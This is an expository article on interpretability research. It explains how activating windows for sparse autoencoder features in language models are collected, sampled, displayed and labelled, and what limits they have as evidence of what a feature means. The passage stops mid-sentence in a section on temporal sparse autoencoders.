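# Activating windows in language model feature analysis and their limits as evidence of concept meaning

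## What a feature is and how its activating windows are made

An activating window is a short span of text around a point where a unit inside a language model is highly active. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, collect many such windows and read them to guess what the unit responds to. They then give the unit a short descriptive label, such as "Arabic script" or "harmful requests". In recent work the unit is usually a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the language model's internal activity from a few simpler pieces. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call characterising features a key step in almost all uses of SAEs, which include steering a model's behaviour, tracing its computations and exploring its training data.

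### Tokens, internal vectors and neurons

A language model reads and writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For every token in the input, each layer of the model computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many of these studies use, the main vector at each layer has 2,304 numbers. It holds what the network has computed so far about that token and the text before it. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the vector at the fortieth token can depend only on the first forty tokens.

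The obvious things to interpret in such a vector are its individual numbers, which at certain places in the network are the outputs of neurons. But many neurons are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that they don't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

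The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or weighted combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many features. This works because few features are present at once, so the overall pattern of neuron activity is usually enough to identify them.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which a polysemantic neuron improves a model's predictions even without superposition. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.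 If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder turns a vector into features

An SAE gives up on neurons as the unit and looks for directions. Researchers choose one place in the language model, collect its internal vectors over a very large amount of text, and train the SAE to rebuild each vector from a small number of active features. Bricken and colleagues used about 8 billion vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and trained SAEs with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. In its standard form an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

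f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's internal vector at one token, with n entries. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows and n columns, where m is the number of features and is normally much larger than n. The offset b_enc has one entry per feature. The offset b_dec has n entries; the encoder subtracts it at the start and the decoder adds it back at the end. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The encoder's output, f, is a list of m numbers whose i-th entry, f_i, is the activation of feature i at that token. The decoder matrix W_dec has n rows and m columns, and its i-th column is the direction of feature i. The decoder's output, x̂, is the reconstruction of x.

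For a single feature, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds an offset, and keeps the result if it is positive. The decoder multiplies the feature's direction by that result and adds it to the rebuilt vector. The result, called the activation, measures how much of the feature is in use, and the direction specifies what the feature contributes. Zhang and Wang (2026) draw this distinction in almost the same words in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

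Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following quantity small, on average over tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared difference between x and x̂ penalises the SAE for rebuilding x inaccurately. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant λ, penalises it for using many features at once. Bricken and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the L1 penalty without changing x̂, by making activations smaller and directions longer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

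Another design, TopK, drops the L1 penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder computes its weighted sums, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, so training minimises only the rebuilding error. Suppose four features have sums of 3.1, 0.4, −0.2 and 1.7. ReLU gives activations of 3.1, 0.4, 0 and 1.7, with three features on. TopK with k = 2 gives 3.1, 0, 0 and 1.7. The number of active features, written L0, varies from token to token under ReLU but equals k under TopK, as *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out. TopK also avoids a distortion caused by the L1 penalty, which pulls every positive activation downward.

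What it means for a feature to be off at a token differs slightly between ReLU and TopK. Under ReLU, a feature is on whenever its own sum is positive, regardless of the other features. Under TopK, it also depends on the other features' sums, so a sum of 0.4 can count as on at a token where few other features are active and as off at a token where many have larger sums.

Real SAEs are large. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The features therefore left a good part of the model's activity unexplained. The training objective also doesn't refer to meaning. Training produces a set of numbered directions, which are candidate units of analysis but not yet concepts, and somebody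 still has to find out what each one responds to.

### From a corpus to a window

Tian and colleagues' procedure is a good example because it is close to standard. They follow *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, and researchers were still using much the same procedure in 2026.

Making activating windows starts with a corpus. Tian and colleagues sample 2 million tokens from OpenWebText (an open collection of web pages) for one group of SAEs, and 2 million from the uncopyrighted part of the Pile (a mixed collection of text) for another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes the same quantity from FineWeb, a newer web collection. The language model then processes the text in 15,625 sequences of 128 tokens each. This fixed length limits what any feature can respond to, because a token at position 90 has only 89 tokens of context,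 however long the original document was.

The SAE's encoder computes an activation for every feature at every token. With 65,536 features, that comes to about 131 billion activations, nearly all of them zero. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or fill empty space, because some SAEs were not trained on them.

Next the researchers rank each feature's activations from highest to lowest. A simple ranking would often return the same passage several times, because a feature tends to activate on neighbouring tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which describes the SAEBench procedure in more detail than most papers, therefore takes only peaks whose windows do not overlap. Tian and colleagues cut a window of 21 tokens, or about fifteen English words, with 10 tokens on either side of the chosen token. A token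 near the edge of its sequence has fewer tokens on one side.

The 10 tokens after the peak token cannot have contributed to its activation, because information flows only from left to right. They are included to help the reader understand the passage. The 10 tokens before the peak can have contributed, but so can every earlier token in the sequence. For a peak at position 100, the window shows only 10 of the 99 preceding tokens. Some features stay off when researchers run the window through the model without the earlier text.

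The window must also show which tokens activated the feature. For human readers, Templeton and colleagues shade each token on a scale from white (no activation) to orange (the strongest activation). A language model that writes the label gets plain text, so Karvonen and colleagues put double angle brackets around the active tokens, and Tian and colleagues use double curly braces. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* puts brackets around each token whose activation exceeds 1% of the maximum in the feature's top windows. Unlike shading, these brackets don't show how strong the activation is, so a token at 2% of the maximum is marked the same way as the token at the peak.

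For example, the windows for one feature in Tian and colleagues include excerpts from a line of C code, a programmer's question about a folder in a Java project, and a remark that some check does not take up much computing power. In each window, the braces surround the token "resource".

The last step is to label the feature. A person can write the label, but with thousands or millions of features, a language model usually does it. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of collecting the examples on which a feature is active, passing them to a language model, and asking what they have in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses the open model Qwen3-32B for this, limits its reply to 128 tokens, and then has the same model score the labels on other text.

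Some features fire too rarely to provide enough activating windows. Tian and colleagues require 15 activating examples, so they exclude any feature that fires fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the sample contained no activating windows for them.

### Which activations become windows

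A feature that is active on 0.01% of tokens has about 200 active tokens in a corpus of 2 million. A set of 15 windows can cover only a small part of these, so what a reader sees depends on the rule for choosing the windows.

Sampling from the top takes only the highest activations. Random sampling among activations gives every token on which the feature is active the same chance, however weak the activation. Importance-weighted sampling picks a token with a probability equal to its activation divided by the sum of all the feature's activations, so a token with activation 6 is three times as likely to be picked as one with activation 2.

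To sample by activation interval, researchers divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into bands of equal width and draw examples from each band. Bricken and colleagues sampled this way, with 11 bands, because in earlier work they had seen many neurons that looked consistent in their strongest examples but mixed in weaker ones. A variant uses quantiles, bands that each hold the same number of active tokens and so differ in width. A scoring method by the research group EleutherAI draws its activating texts from different quantiles. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, also lists this method.

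How much these rules differ in their results depends on how a feature's activations are distributed, and weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones. Suppose a feature has 1,000 active tokens and a maximum activation of 9. Of these tokens, 900 have activations below 3, averaging 1; 90 have activations between 3 and 6, averaging 4; and 10 have activations above 6, averaging 7. The expected make-up of a sample is then as follows.

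| Sampling rule | Below 3 | 3 to 6 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest activations | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random among activations | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Importance-weighted | 68% | 27% | 5% |
| Equal draws from three intervals | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Drawing equally from quantiles would give the same proportions as random sampling, with less random variation. Interval sampling shows the reader every strength of activation, but it does not show how common each strength is. In this example, the top band supplies a third of the sample but contains only 1% of the active tokens.

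Tian and colleagues combine two of the rules, with 10 top examples and 5 importance-weighted ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes a version in which the weighted draw includes only activations weaker than all the top examples. For the invented feature, ten of the 15 windows would come from the strongest 1% of active tokens, three or four from the weakest 90%, and one or two from the middle. This is a sensible way to form a first guess, since strong activations tend to be the clearest, but the windows are not a typical sample of what the feature does.

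### What public dashboards display

Most people view windows on a dashboard, a web page that gathers what researchers have recorded about one feature. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors. According to *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, a feature's page shows its top activations, some statistics, and an automatic explanation that visitors can vote on or replace with their own. Visitors can also type in new text and see at once whether the feature responds.

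Feature 46 in an SAE for the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small is a typical entry on Neuronpedia, which counts layers from zero and so calls this one layer 4. Neuronpedia built the feature's dashboard from 24,576 OpenWebText sequences of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. The feature's listed density, the share of tokens on which it is active, is 0.010%, which implies about 300 active tokens. Two different language models labeled it "instances of the word 'windows'" and "mentions of windows in various contexts".

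The page also lists output tokens that the feature's direction pushes up or down, as positive and negative logits. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The ten highest tokens for feature 46 include "windows", "pane", "sill" and "tint", along with "hips" and "pots", which fit less obviously. These lists come from the feature's direction and the model's output weights, so they are a different kind of evidence from the activating windows shown beside them.

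Settings vary between dashboards. For a feature of a larger Google model, Neuronpedia used 238,145 sequences of 512 tokens (about 122 million tokens) from collections of chat conversations. The strongest examples in a corpus of that size are a much more extreme selection than those in 3 million tokens, and they come from a different kind of writing. One of the site's labelling methods gives the language model 24 tokens around the maximum activation instead of 21 and adds the top ten logits, so the label rests partly on the feature's expected effect on the output. To compare two labels, a reader has to check the corpus, the sequence length, the sampling rule and what the labelling model was given.

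### Three claims that a label can make

The two labels on feature 46 are similar, but different evidence would prove them wrong. If the feature also fires strongly on "glazing", then "Instances of the word 'windows'" is false, while "Mentions of windows in various contexts" might be supported. In a more striking case, from the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B, one language model labeled a feature "con" and another labeled it "science/tech". Neuronpedia shows the same excerpt beside both labels, about a study population that was "non-consecutively included".

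"Con" is a claim about the trigger, which is whatever in the input turns the feature on. Windows are direct evidence about this kind of claim because they record inputs on which the feature was active. A trigger claim can be as modest as naming a word, a fragment or a punctuation mark, and anyone with access to the model can test it by typing in new text.

"Science/tech" reads more naturally as a claim that the feature tracks a concept. To test that claim, researchers need a construct, which is a concept defined without reference to the feature's own activations. Bricken and colleagues had one for Arabic script, since its characters occupy known blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number. They could then check the feature's specificity (whether Arabic text was usually present when the feature was on) and its sensitivity (whether the feature was usually on when Arabic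 text was present). Specificity, measured as the share of active cases in which the concept is present, is also called precision. They chose their examples because the concepts were easy to define, and they concede that simple definitions would be hard to write for most features, such as one that responds to text about fantasy games.

Windows are weaker evidence for concept claims because one stretch of text has many properties at once. Zhang and Wang give the example of the token "Socrates" in a syllogism, which is a particular word, a name, the subject of a premise, a term in a logical argument and a capitalised string. They use it to argue that individual tokens are poor units for explaining a model's output, but windows have the same problem, because a window that peaks on "Socrates" is compatible with every one of those readings. More windows help only if they separate these properties,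 and ten top examples that all share the same word do not.

A label can also imply something about what the model does with the feature. People who call a feature a model's "deception feature" usually mean that it plays a part in deceiving, not just that it activates on text about deception. Templeton and colleagues test first whether the concept is present when the feature is active, and then whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour in a fitting way. These are separate questions because, as Bricken and colleagues point out, SAEs are trained only on the model's internal activity, so a feature could in principle reflect a regularity in the text that the rest of the model never uses.

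They also shuffled the weights of their trained language model, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Their windows would support an accurate claim about what triggers them, even though the model no longer did anything sensible with those words.

Suppose every activating window for a feature contains an apology with the word "sorry" in it. Most readers would label the feature "apology", but "the word 'sorry'" fits the windows equally well.

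## What a window shows about the words that turn a feature on

Windows are good evidence about how that feature responds to the word "sorry", but they cannot settle whether it tracks apologies. Recording an activation involves no interpretation, and anyone who runs the same text through the same model and SAE should get the same number. The text also comes from ordinary writing, so it resembles what the model processes in use. Windows can therefore reveal triggers that researchers would not think to include in test sentences they invent.

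### Reading a window from left to right

Words after the peak token cannot affect the activation there. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to turn windows into explicit rules, therefore begins by deleting every sentence that follows the peak token. A reader can similarly cover the text to the right of the peak before asking what turned the feature on.

Suppose a feature peaks on "sorry" in the invented window "I am sorry that the parcel arrived late". The model had processed only "I am sorry" when it computed that activation, so the activation could not have depended on the later words that a label such as "apologies for late deliveries" relies on. The same label would be possible if the peak fell on "late". Likewise, a feature can depend on what a question is about if it peaks on the question mark, but not if it peaks on the opening "Why".

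Comparing windows narrows the possibilities further. Whatever stays constant across them may be the trigger, and whatever varies is probably unnecessary. If the peak token is always "sorry" and the words before it differ, "sorry" alone may be enough to turn the feature on. If the peak token varies but always follows "despite", the earlier word matters. If the windows on "sorry" come from novels, emails and football forums, the feature is unlikely to be specific to customer service.

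Sometimes a feature's activating windows share no particular word. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the longer paper on the same method, describes a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens if they belong to a sequence that has already occurred in the text, in the form "ab...ab". The common element is a relation between tokens, which a reader can see only when the window contains both occurrences of the sequence.

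A word can also recur across windows for reasons unrelated to the feature. English writers put "for" in front of "example" so often that most windows for an "example" feature will contain both words, whether or not "for" helps activate the feature.

### Peaks just before and just after a task is completed

The position of the peak can separate features that would otherwise get the same label. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) examined how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", for instance, the model should continue with "slow". Working mainly with Gemma 1 2B, they found executor features, which peak on the token just before the task is complete, and detector features, which are active on the token that completes it.

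To measure the difference, the researchers sorted the tokens of such prompts by role and added up each feature's activation for each role. Averaged over tasks, the executor features had 89.80% of their activation on the arrows and 6.46% on the answers. The detector features had 96.76% on the answers and almost none on the arrows. The executors' share on the arrows is high partly because the researchers found these features by starting from the model's average internal vector at the arrows.

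Windows from ordinary text, which has no such arrows, are more independent evidence. An executor for antonyms activates on "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", and its strongest examples include "both local and remote" and "the tropical and temperate". The strongest examples for an executor that translates into English include "joie de vivre (joy of life".

In these windows, the words after the peak help the reader interpret the feature, even though they cannot have affected its activation at the peak. Without those words, the antonym windows are phrases ending in "and", and "the word 'and'" would be a natural label. The full text shows that an opposite follows each time. Because the model learned to predict continuations like these, a regularity after the peak suggests that the feature is related to the coming word.

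That suggestion concerns the feature's role, so windows cannot confirm it. Kharlapenko and colleagues confirmed it by intervening in the model. They added executor features, one at a time, to prompts without examples. Most improved performance on just one task, though some improved it on several similar tasks, such as translations. Suppressing the detectors also reduced the executors' activations, though only weakly for two of the tasks.

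### From a window to a tested trigger

Comparing windows produces a guess about what triggers a feature, which can be tested by editing the text. Neuron to Graph, a 2023 algorithm, automated this process for the neurons of a six-layer language model. It starts with the texts that activate a neuron most. Suppose one of them is "Thank you for waiting. I am very sorry for the delay", and the neuron's activation on "sorry" is 8.

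The algorithm first prunes the text by removing everything except the peak token, then restoring the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. In the invented example, "sorry" alone gives an activation of 1.6, "very sorry" gives 2.0 and "am very sorry" gives 6.0. The algorithm stops there because 6.0 is more than half of the original 8.0.

It then measures how much each remaining token matters, by replacing it with a padding token and recomputing the activation on "sorry":

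importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ activation without masking)

If masking "am" lowers the activation from 6.0 to 1.2, the importance of "am" is 1 − 1.2/6.0 = 0.8. If masking "very" lowers it only to 5.4, the importance of "very" is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, which Foote and colleagues found to work well, "am" stays and "very" becomes a wildcard that any token can match.

A helper model then proposes likely replacements for each important token before the peak, using the words on both sides of that token. The algorithm keeps replacements that preserve at least half of the pruned text's activation, which makes the threshold 3.0 here. If "are very sorry" gives 5.0, "feel very sorry" gives 4.5 and "is very sorry" gives 1.5, the algorithm keeps the first two and discards the third.

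Finally, the algorithm merges the surviving sequences from all the texts into a tree that it reads backwards from the peak. For this text the pattern is "am", "are" or "feel", followed by any one token, then "sorry". Unlike a set of windows, the pattern gives a definite prediction for any new text.

In this example, the edits show that "sorry" is not enough by itself to activate the neuron, even though it is the peak token in every window. The neuron also stays on for "feel very sorry", which often expresses pity, so "apology" seems a less secure label. But the algorithm substitutes only tokens before the peak, so it would never try "apologise" in place of "sorry" unless another window already contained that word.

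Foote and colleagues tested the patterns on real neurons, using 20 strongly activating texts for each. They built each pattern from ten texts and tested it on the other ten, counting the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. They compared the patterns with two simple lookup rules. One predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that made it fire in the first ten texts, and the other also requires the same five preceding tokens.

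| Layer | Rule | Predicted firings that were real | Real firings that the rule predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Token alone | 45% | 89% |
| First | Token and five before it | 97% | 13% |
| First | Neuron to Graph | 67% | 84% |
| Sixth | Token alone | 20% | 81% |
| Sixth | Token and five before it | 86% | 26% |
| Sixth | Neuron to Graph | 38% | 68% |

The last column gives perhaps the best numerical evidence in favor of windows. A list of tokens from only ten texts covered 89% of the firings in new texts for the first layer and 81% for the sixth. Windows are evidently a good guide to which tokens a neuron fires on, but a poorer guide to when it fires on them, since most of the token list's predictions were wrong in both layers. Adding context through Neuron to Graph removed many of the false predictions and reduced coverage modestly, but most of its predictions in the sixth layer were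 still wrong. All the test texts were among the neuron's 20 strongest, so little can be concluded about weaker activations.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* later applied an improved version to SAE features, building each pattern from up to 16 randomly chosen active tokens instead of the strongest ones. The patterns fitted best when the SAE had many features and few of them were active at once.

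*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language that can express a category such as "any colour", which patterns made of exact tokens cannot. A pattern can name an exact string, all the forms of a word, or a field of related words, and it can require a context, as in colour words used in a political context. A language model writes the pattern after reading a feature's top ten windows. Across three sets of SAE features, these patterns predicted activations about as well as ordinary prose labels.

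In a study with 24 AI experts, the patterns also helped people avoid reading too much into a label. Each participant read a description of a feature, then wrote three phrases that should activate it and a near miss that should not. One feature fired on variants of "expected to". Its prose label described this trigger accurately but also suggested a doubtful link to a concept by adding that the phrase often indicates anticipation of future events. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the feature activated strongly.

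Participants did at least as well with the patterns on 9 of the 12 features. One of the features they did worse on fires on days of the week inside full sentences. Because the pattern included only the days, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

### Searching for triggers without a corpus

Edited windows still start from whatever the corpus contained. An alternative is to search directly for text that activates the feature. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, did this with an algorithm that balances activation against readability. For a prompt t of n tokens, it tries to maximise

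L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H

where f(t) is the activation and H is the cross-entropy of each token, a measure of how surprising a language model finds it. A larger λ favours more natural text.

The search begins with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ. The algorithm uses gradients, which estimate how changing a token would change the score, to shortlist replacements for each position. It then creates many variants that differ from a prompt by one token, keeps the best for each λ, and repeats this 300 times. The resulting prompts range from fairly natural ones to near-gibberish with very high activations.

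The paper's main case is a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, that responds to phrases for introducing examples. The search found "for example", "i.e." and "eg", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample". It also found stacked phrases such as "(ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately and that including more than one raises its activation. Top windows would easily have revealed the ordinary phrases, but a corpus would rarely contain the misspellings and might not contain the stacked phrases at all.

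They also found that the neuron was mainly about examples only at activations above 5, and that many other kinds of prompts could bring it up to that level.

A search can fail to find a trigger that exists. Across 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one unsuccessful run is weak evidence that no trigger exists. A search also doesn't always improve on a corpus when the text has to look ordinary. In a test on random directions inside the model, Thompson and colleagues limited the search to prompts with cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper end for ordinary 12-token passages. The best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than this limited search.

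In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of search to SAE features. They hand-picked 205 features from the later layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and rated each as low, medium or high on density, vocabulary diversity and locality. For the Gemma features, low density means under 0.1% and high means over 0.5%. Vocabulary diversity is the range of words that activate the feature, from a single word to many related ones. Locality is how far the activation spreads, from a sharp peak on one token to a whole paragraph, as with a feature for French text.

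Graham and colleagues' best search method added a second model that rewrites the less important tokens to make the prompt more natural. Its prompts activated 96.9% of the features compared more strongly than the top corpus examples did. Corpus examples appear to do much worse here than in *Fluent Dreaming*, but the fluency limit was looser, allowing cross-entropy up to 9. That limit was based on human-written text, but it still admits some odd prompts.

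Two of the cases show how the search can correct a label or a reading of the windows. The top corpus examples for one feature suggested that it fired mainly on recent celebrities, but the search found prompts naming famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. For another feature, the Neuronpedia label was misleading, and the search showed that the feature fired mostly on the number "1". The prompts GPT-4o wrote from the label and the corpus examples missed this trigger.

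A simpler method is to try every token. Liu, Li and colleagues built an agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) that can insert each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary into a short template and record the activation. The simplest template is the marker that opens a text, followed by the token.

For one feature, 45 corpus examples from Neuronpedia mostly featured the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. They included the Italian "nel" and "nei", which combine "in" with "the". The agent's final description was Italian words of this kind, and it passed all of the agent's own tests.

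Another feature did not activate on any token. When the agent put "Despite" in front of the tokens, 39 of them activated the feature, with "soundness" and "flawless" among the strongest. The tokens were the same in both scans, so the added word must have caused the change.

Even so, corpus windows were the better starting point overall. Liu and colleagues scored descriptions of 100 features by whether matching prompts activated the feature and near misses did not. Descriptions that started from corpus examples scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after the agent revised them. Those that started from single-token scans scored 72.7% and then 88.5%.

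Researchers can also estimate a feature's triggers without running any text through the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares the vector the model assigns to each input token with the direction the feature's encoder reads. A close match means the token tends to switch the feature on. Because this comparison takes tokens one at a time, it would probably miss a feature that activates only after "Despite".

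### Which features windows describe well

Windows work best for features that respond to few different words, peak sharply and depend little on earlier text. The extreme case is a feature that fires on just one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features using each feature's top 20 activating tokens. At least 60% of these had to be the same word, the gap between the strongest activation and the next had to be at least 30% of the strongest, and the token had to be a complete word.

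Only 364 of the 294,912 features examined in GPT-2 Small qualified, and 91% of those were in the first layer. Without the complete-word rule, 4,227 qualified. The rules may still undercount single-token features, because a feature that fired equally strongly on 20 occurrences of one word would have no gap between its top two activations. The automatic label contained the top token for 64% of the 364 features, compared with 8% of other features. The labels usually identify the trigger of a single-token feature, though a label for another kind of feature may be right without naming any one token.

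Many more features are not this strict but still depend heavily on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures that dependence as the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens.

Windows are harder to interpret when a feature responds to a wider range of words. In ContextBench, the best search methods reached higher activations for features with more diverse vocabularies, while activations on the top corpus examples stayed low. A few windows can show most forms of "sorry", but not every famous person who might activate a feature. All the benchmark's features came from later layers, so the comparison does not cover the early layers, where single-token features are most common.

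Depth in the network matters for similar reasons. Boggust and colleagues found that features in early layers need short patterns, while those in later layers need more combinations and more categories of related words. Later layers also tend to need more of the preceding text. When Foote and colleagues removed earlier tokens step by step, activations in early layers needed very little context to recover, but those in later layers needed much more. One neuron in the fifth layer responded to the phrase "category: reptiles" together with an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae. The distance between the two varied between texts, so a fixed-length window would sometimes leave out the "idae".

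## What is lost when the surrounding text is cut away

If a neuron's activation depends on an earlier "idae" that the window leaves out, the neuron may well stay off when someone runs the window through the model by itself. The recorded activation is still correct, because the model had the earlier text when it computed it.

### Why an activation can vanish

Attention is the step in each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, mixes information from their vectors in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current vector. So when an SAE reads the vector at "sorry", that vector can hold information from words far outside the window.

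Suppose the encoder's weighted sum for a feature is 3.0 at "sorry" in the full text but −0.4 when the model is given only the window. Because the second sum is negative, the feature is off in the window, even though "sorry" and the ten tokens before it are the same in both cases.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated that the vectors of earlier tokens could account for up to about 80% of the variance in the current token's vector in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this overlap arises because neighbouring words share a subject, so cutting the context would not necessarily change 80% of the vector.

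Cutting out a window also moves its words to the start of a sequence, where models behave differently. Many models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at particular positions. Later tokens direct much of their attention to those positions, which researchers call attention sinks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's vectors, but only 3% once they left out the first position. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so the first position is not always the main source of this variance. If a researcher runs a window without the special token that normally opens a text, an ordinary word takes the first position and may get a very unusual vector.

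### How often shortened windows fail

While preparing to measure how reliably features fire on new text, Tian and colleagues found that some of the example texts distributed with SAEBench did not consistently activate the features they were meant to illustrate, probably because of truncation. They therefore ran each feature's shortened examples through the model and kept the feature only if at least 90% of them still activated it. A feature with 15 examples needed at least 14 to pass.

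They applied this rule to 29 SAEs from GemmaScope, Google's public collection, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They began with 2,500 features from each SAE, so the counts below appear to be averages per SAE.

| SAE width (features) | Features checked | Features kept | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51.0% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59.4% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 66.6% |
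| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73.2% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 78.8% |

The share of features excluded rises with each increase in width. This may be because wider SAEs contain more specialised features, which need more context to activate, but the check does not test this. The pattern is less regular among the smaller SAEBench SAEs for Pythia-160M, where the rule excluded 21.0% of features at width 4,000 and 58.1% at 16,000, but between 27% and 48% at 65,000, depending on the type of SAE.

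The 78.8% in the last row is the share of features that were excluded, not the share of windows that stop working when cut out. A feature with 13 working windows is excluded just as one with none is, so the published counts are compatible with anywhere from about 20% to about 89% of all windows still working. The figure would be about 89% if every excluded feature had 13 working windows and every kept feature had 15, and about 20% if the excluded features had none and the kept ones had 14.

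A simple calculation shows how strict the rule is. If every window had an independent 80% chance of still working, the probability of at least 14 successes in 15 would be

0.8¹⁵ + 15 × 0.8¹⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.17

The rule would then exclude about 83% of features, a larger share than in the widest SAEs, even though four in five windows still worked.

The check also doesn't consider how strongly the feature activates, so a window passes even if its activation has dropped sharply. It can't distinguish the effect of losing particular words from the effect of moving the peak closer to the start. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features that don't depend on long contexts. Their later results therefore describe the features for which short windows work best.

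### Restoring the left context step by step

Anyone with access to the model and the original document can measure how much context a particular activation needs. They can keep the peak token fixed, run it with no ordinary text before it, then add back the preceding tokens in stages and plot the activation at the peak token. If the original run began with a special token, every stage should too. The pruning step in Neuron to Graph stops at half the original activation, but this test continues past that point because the whole curve is of interest.

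The invented results below are for three features, each with an activation of 8.0 in the full text.

| Tokens restored before the peak | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 99 (full text) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

An ordinary window, with ten tokens before the peak, contains all the context that feature A depends on. Feature B depends on something 40 to 80 tokens before the peak, so a label based on the window alone would miss it. The next step would be to restore those tokens in smaller groups and edit the words where the activation jumps.

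Feature C's gradual rise is harder to interpret, because the feature may gather evidence from many words or may be weaker near the start of a sequence. Tian and colleagues saw a hint of the second possibility in texts that a language model wrote to activate particular features. About 30% of these texts had five or fewer tokens before the word meant to activate the feature. Most of that 30% still activated it, but they failed more often than texts with longer lead-ins.

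The reader can separate the two explanations by putting unrelated text, as long as the missing text, in front of the window. If feature C recovers, it depended mainly on distance from the start. If it stays weak, the content of the missing text probably mattered. Repeating the test on several windows, including weaker ones, is worthwhile because the same feature can depend on different amounts of context in different texts.

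The reader can also add back the text that came before the original 128-token sequence, which often starts partway through a document. This shows whether leaving out that text affected the recorded activation.

### Do standard SAEs favour local patterns?

Longer windows would not help if the features captured mostly local patterns. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs are biased toward such patterns because their training ignores token order. Their example is a Gemma feature labelled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences".

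The vectors an SAE reads do contain context. The argument concerns the training loss, which adds up a separate rebuilding error and penalty for each token, so that shuffling the tokens' vectors would leave the total unchanged. Lubana and colleagues show that minimising such a sum amounts to assuming in advance that

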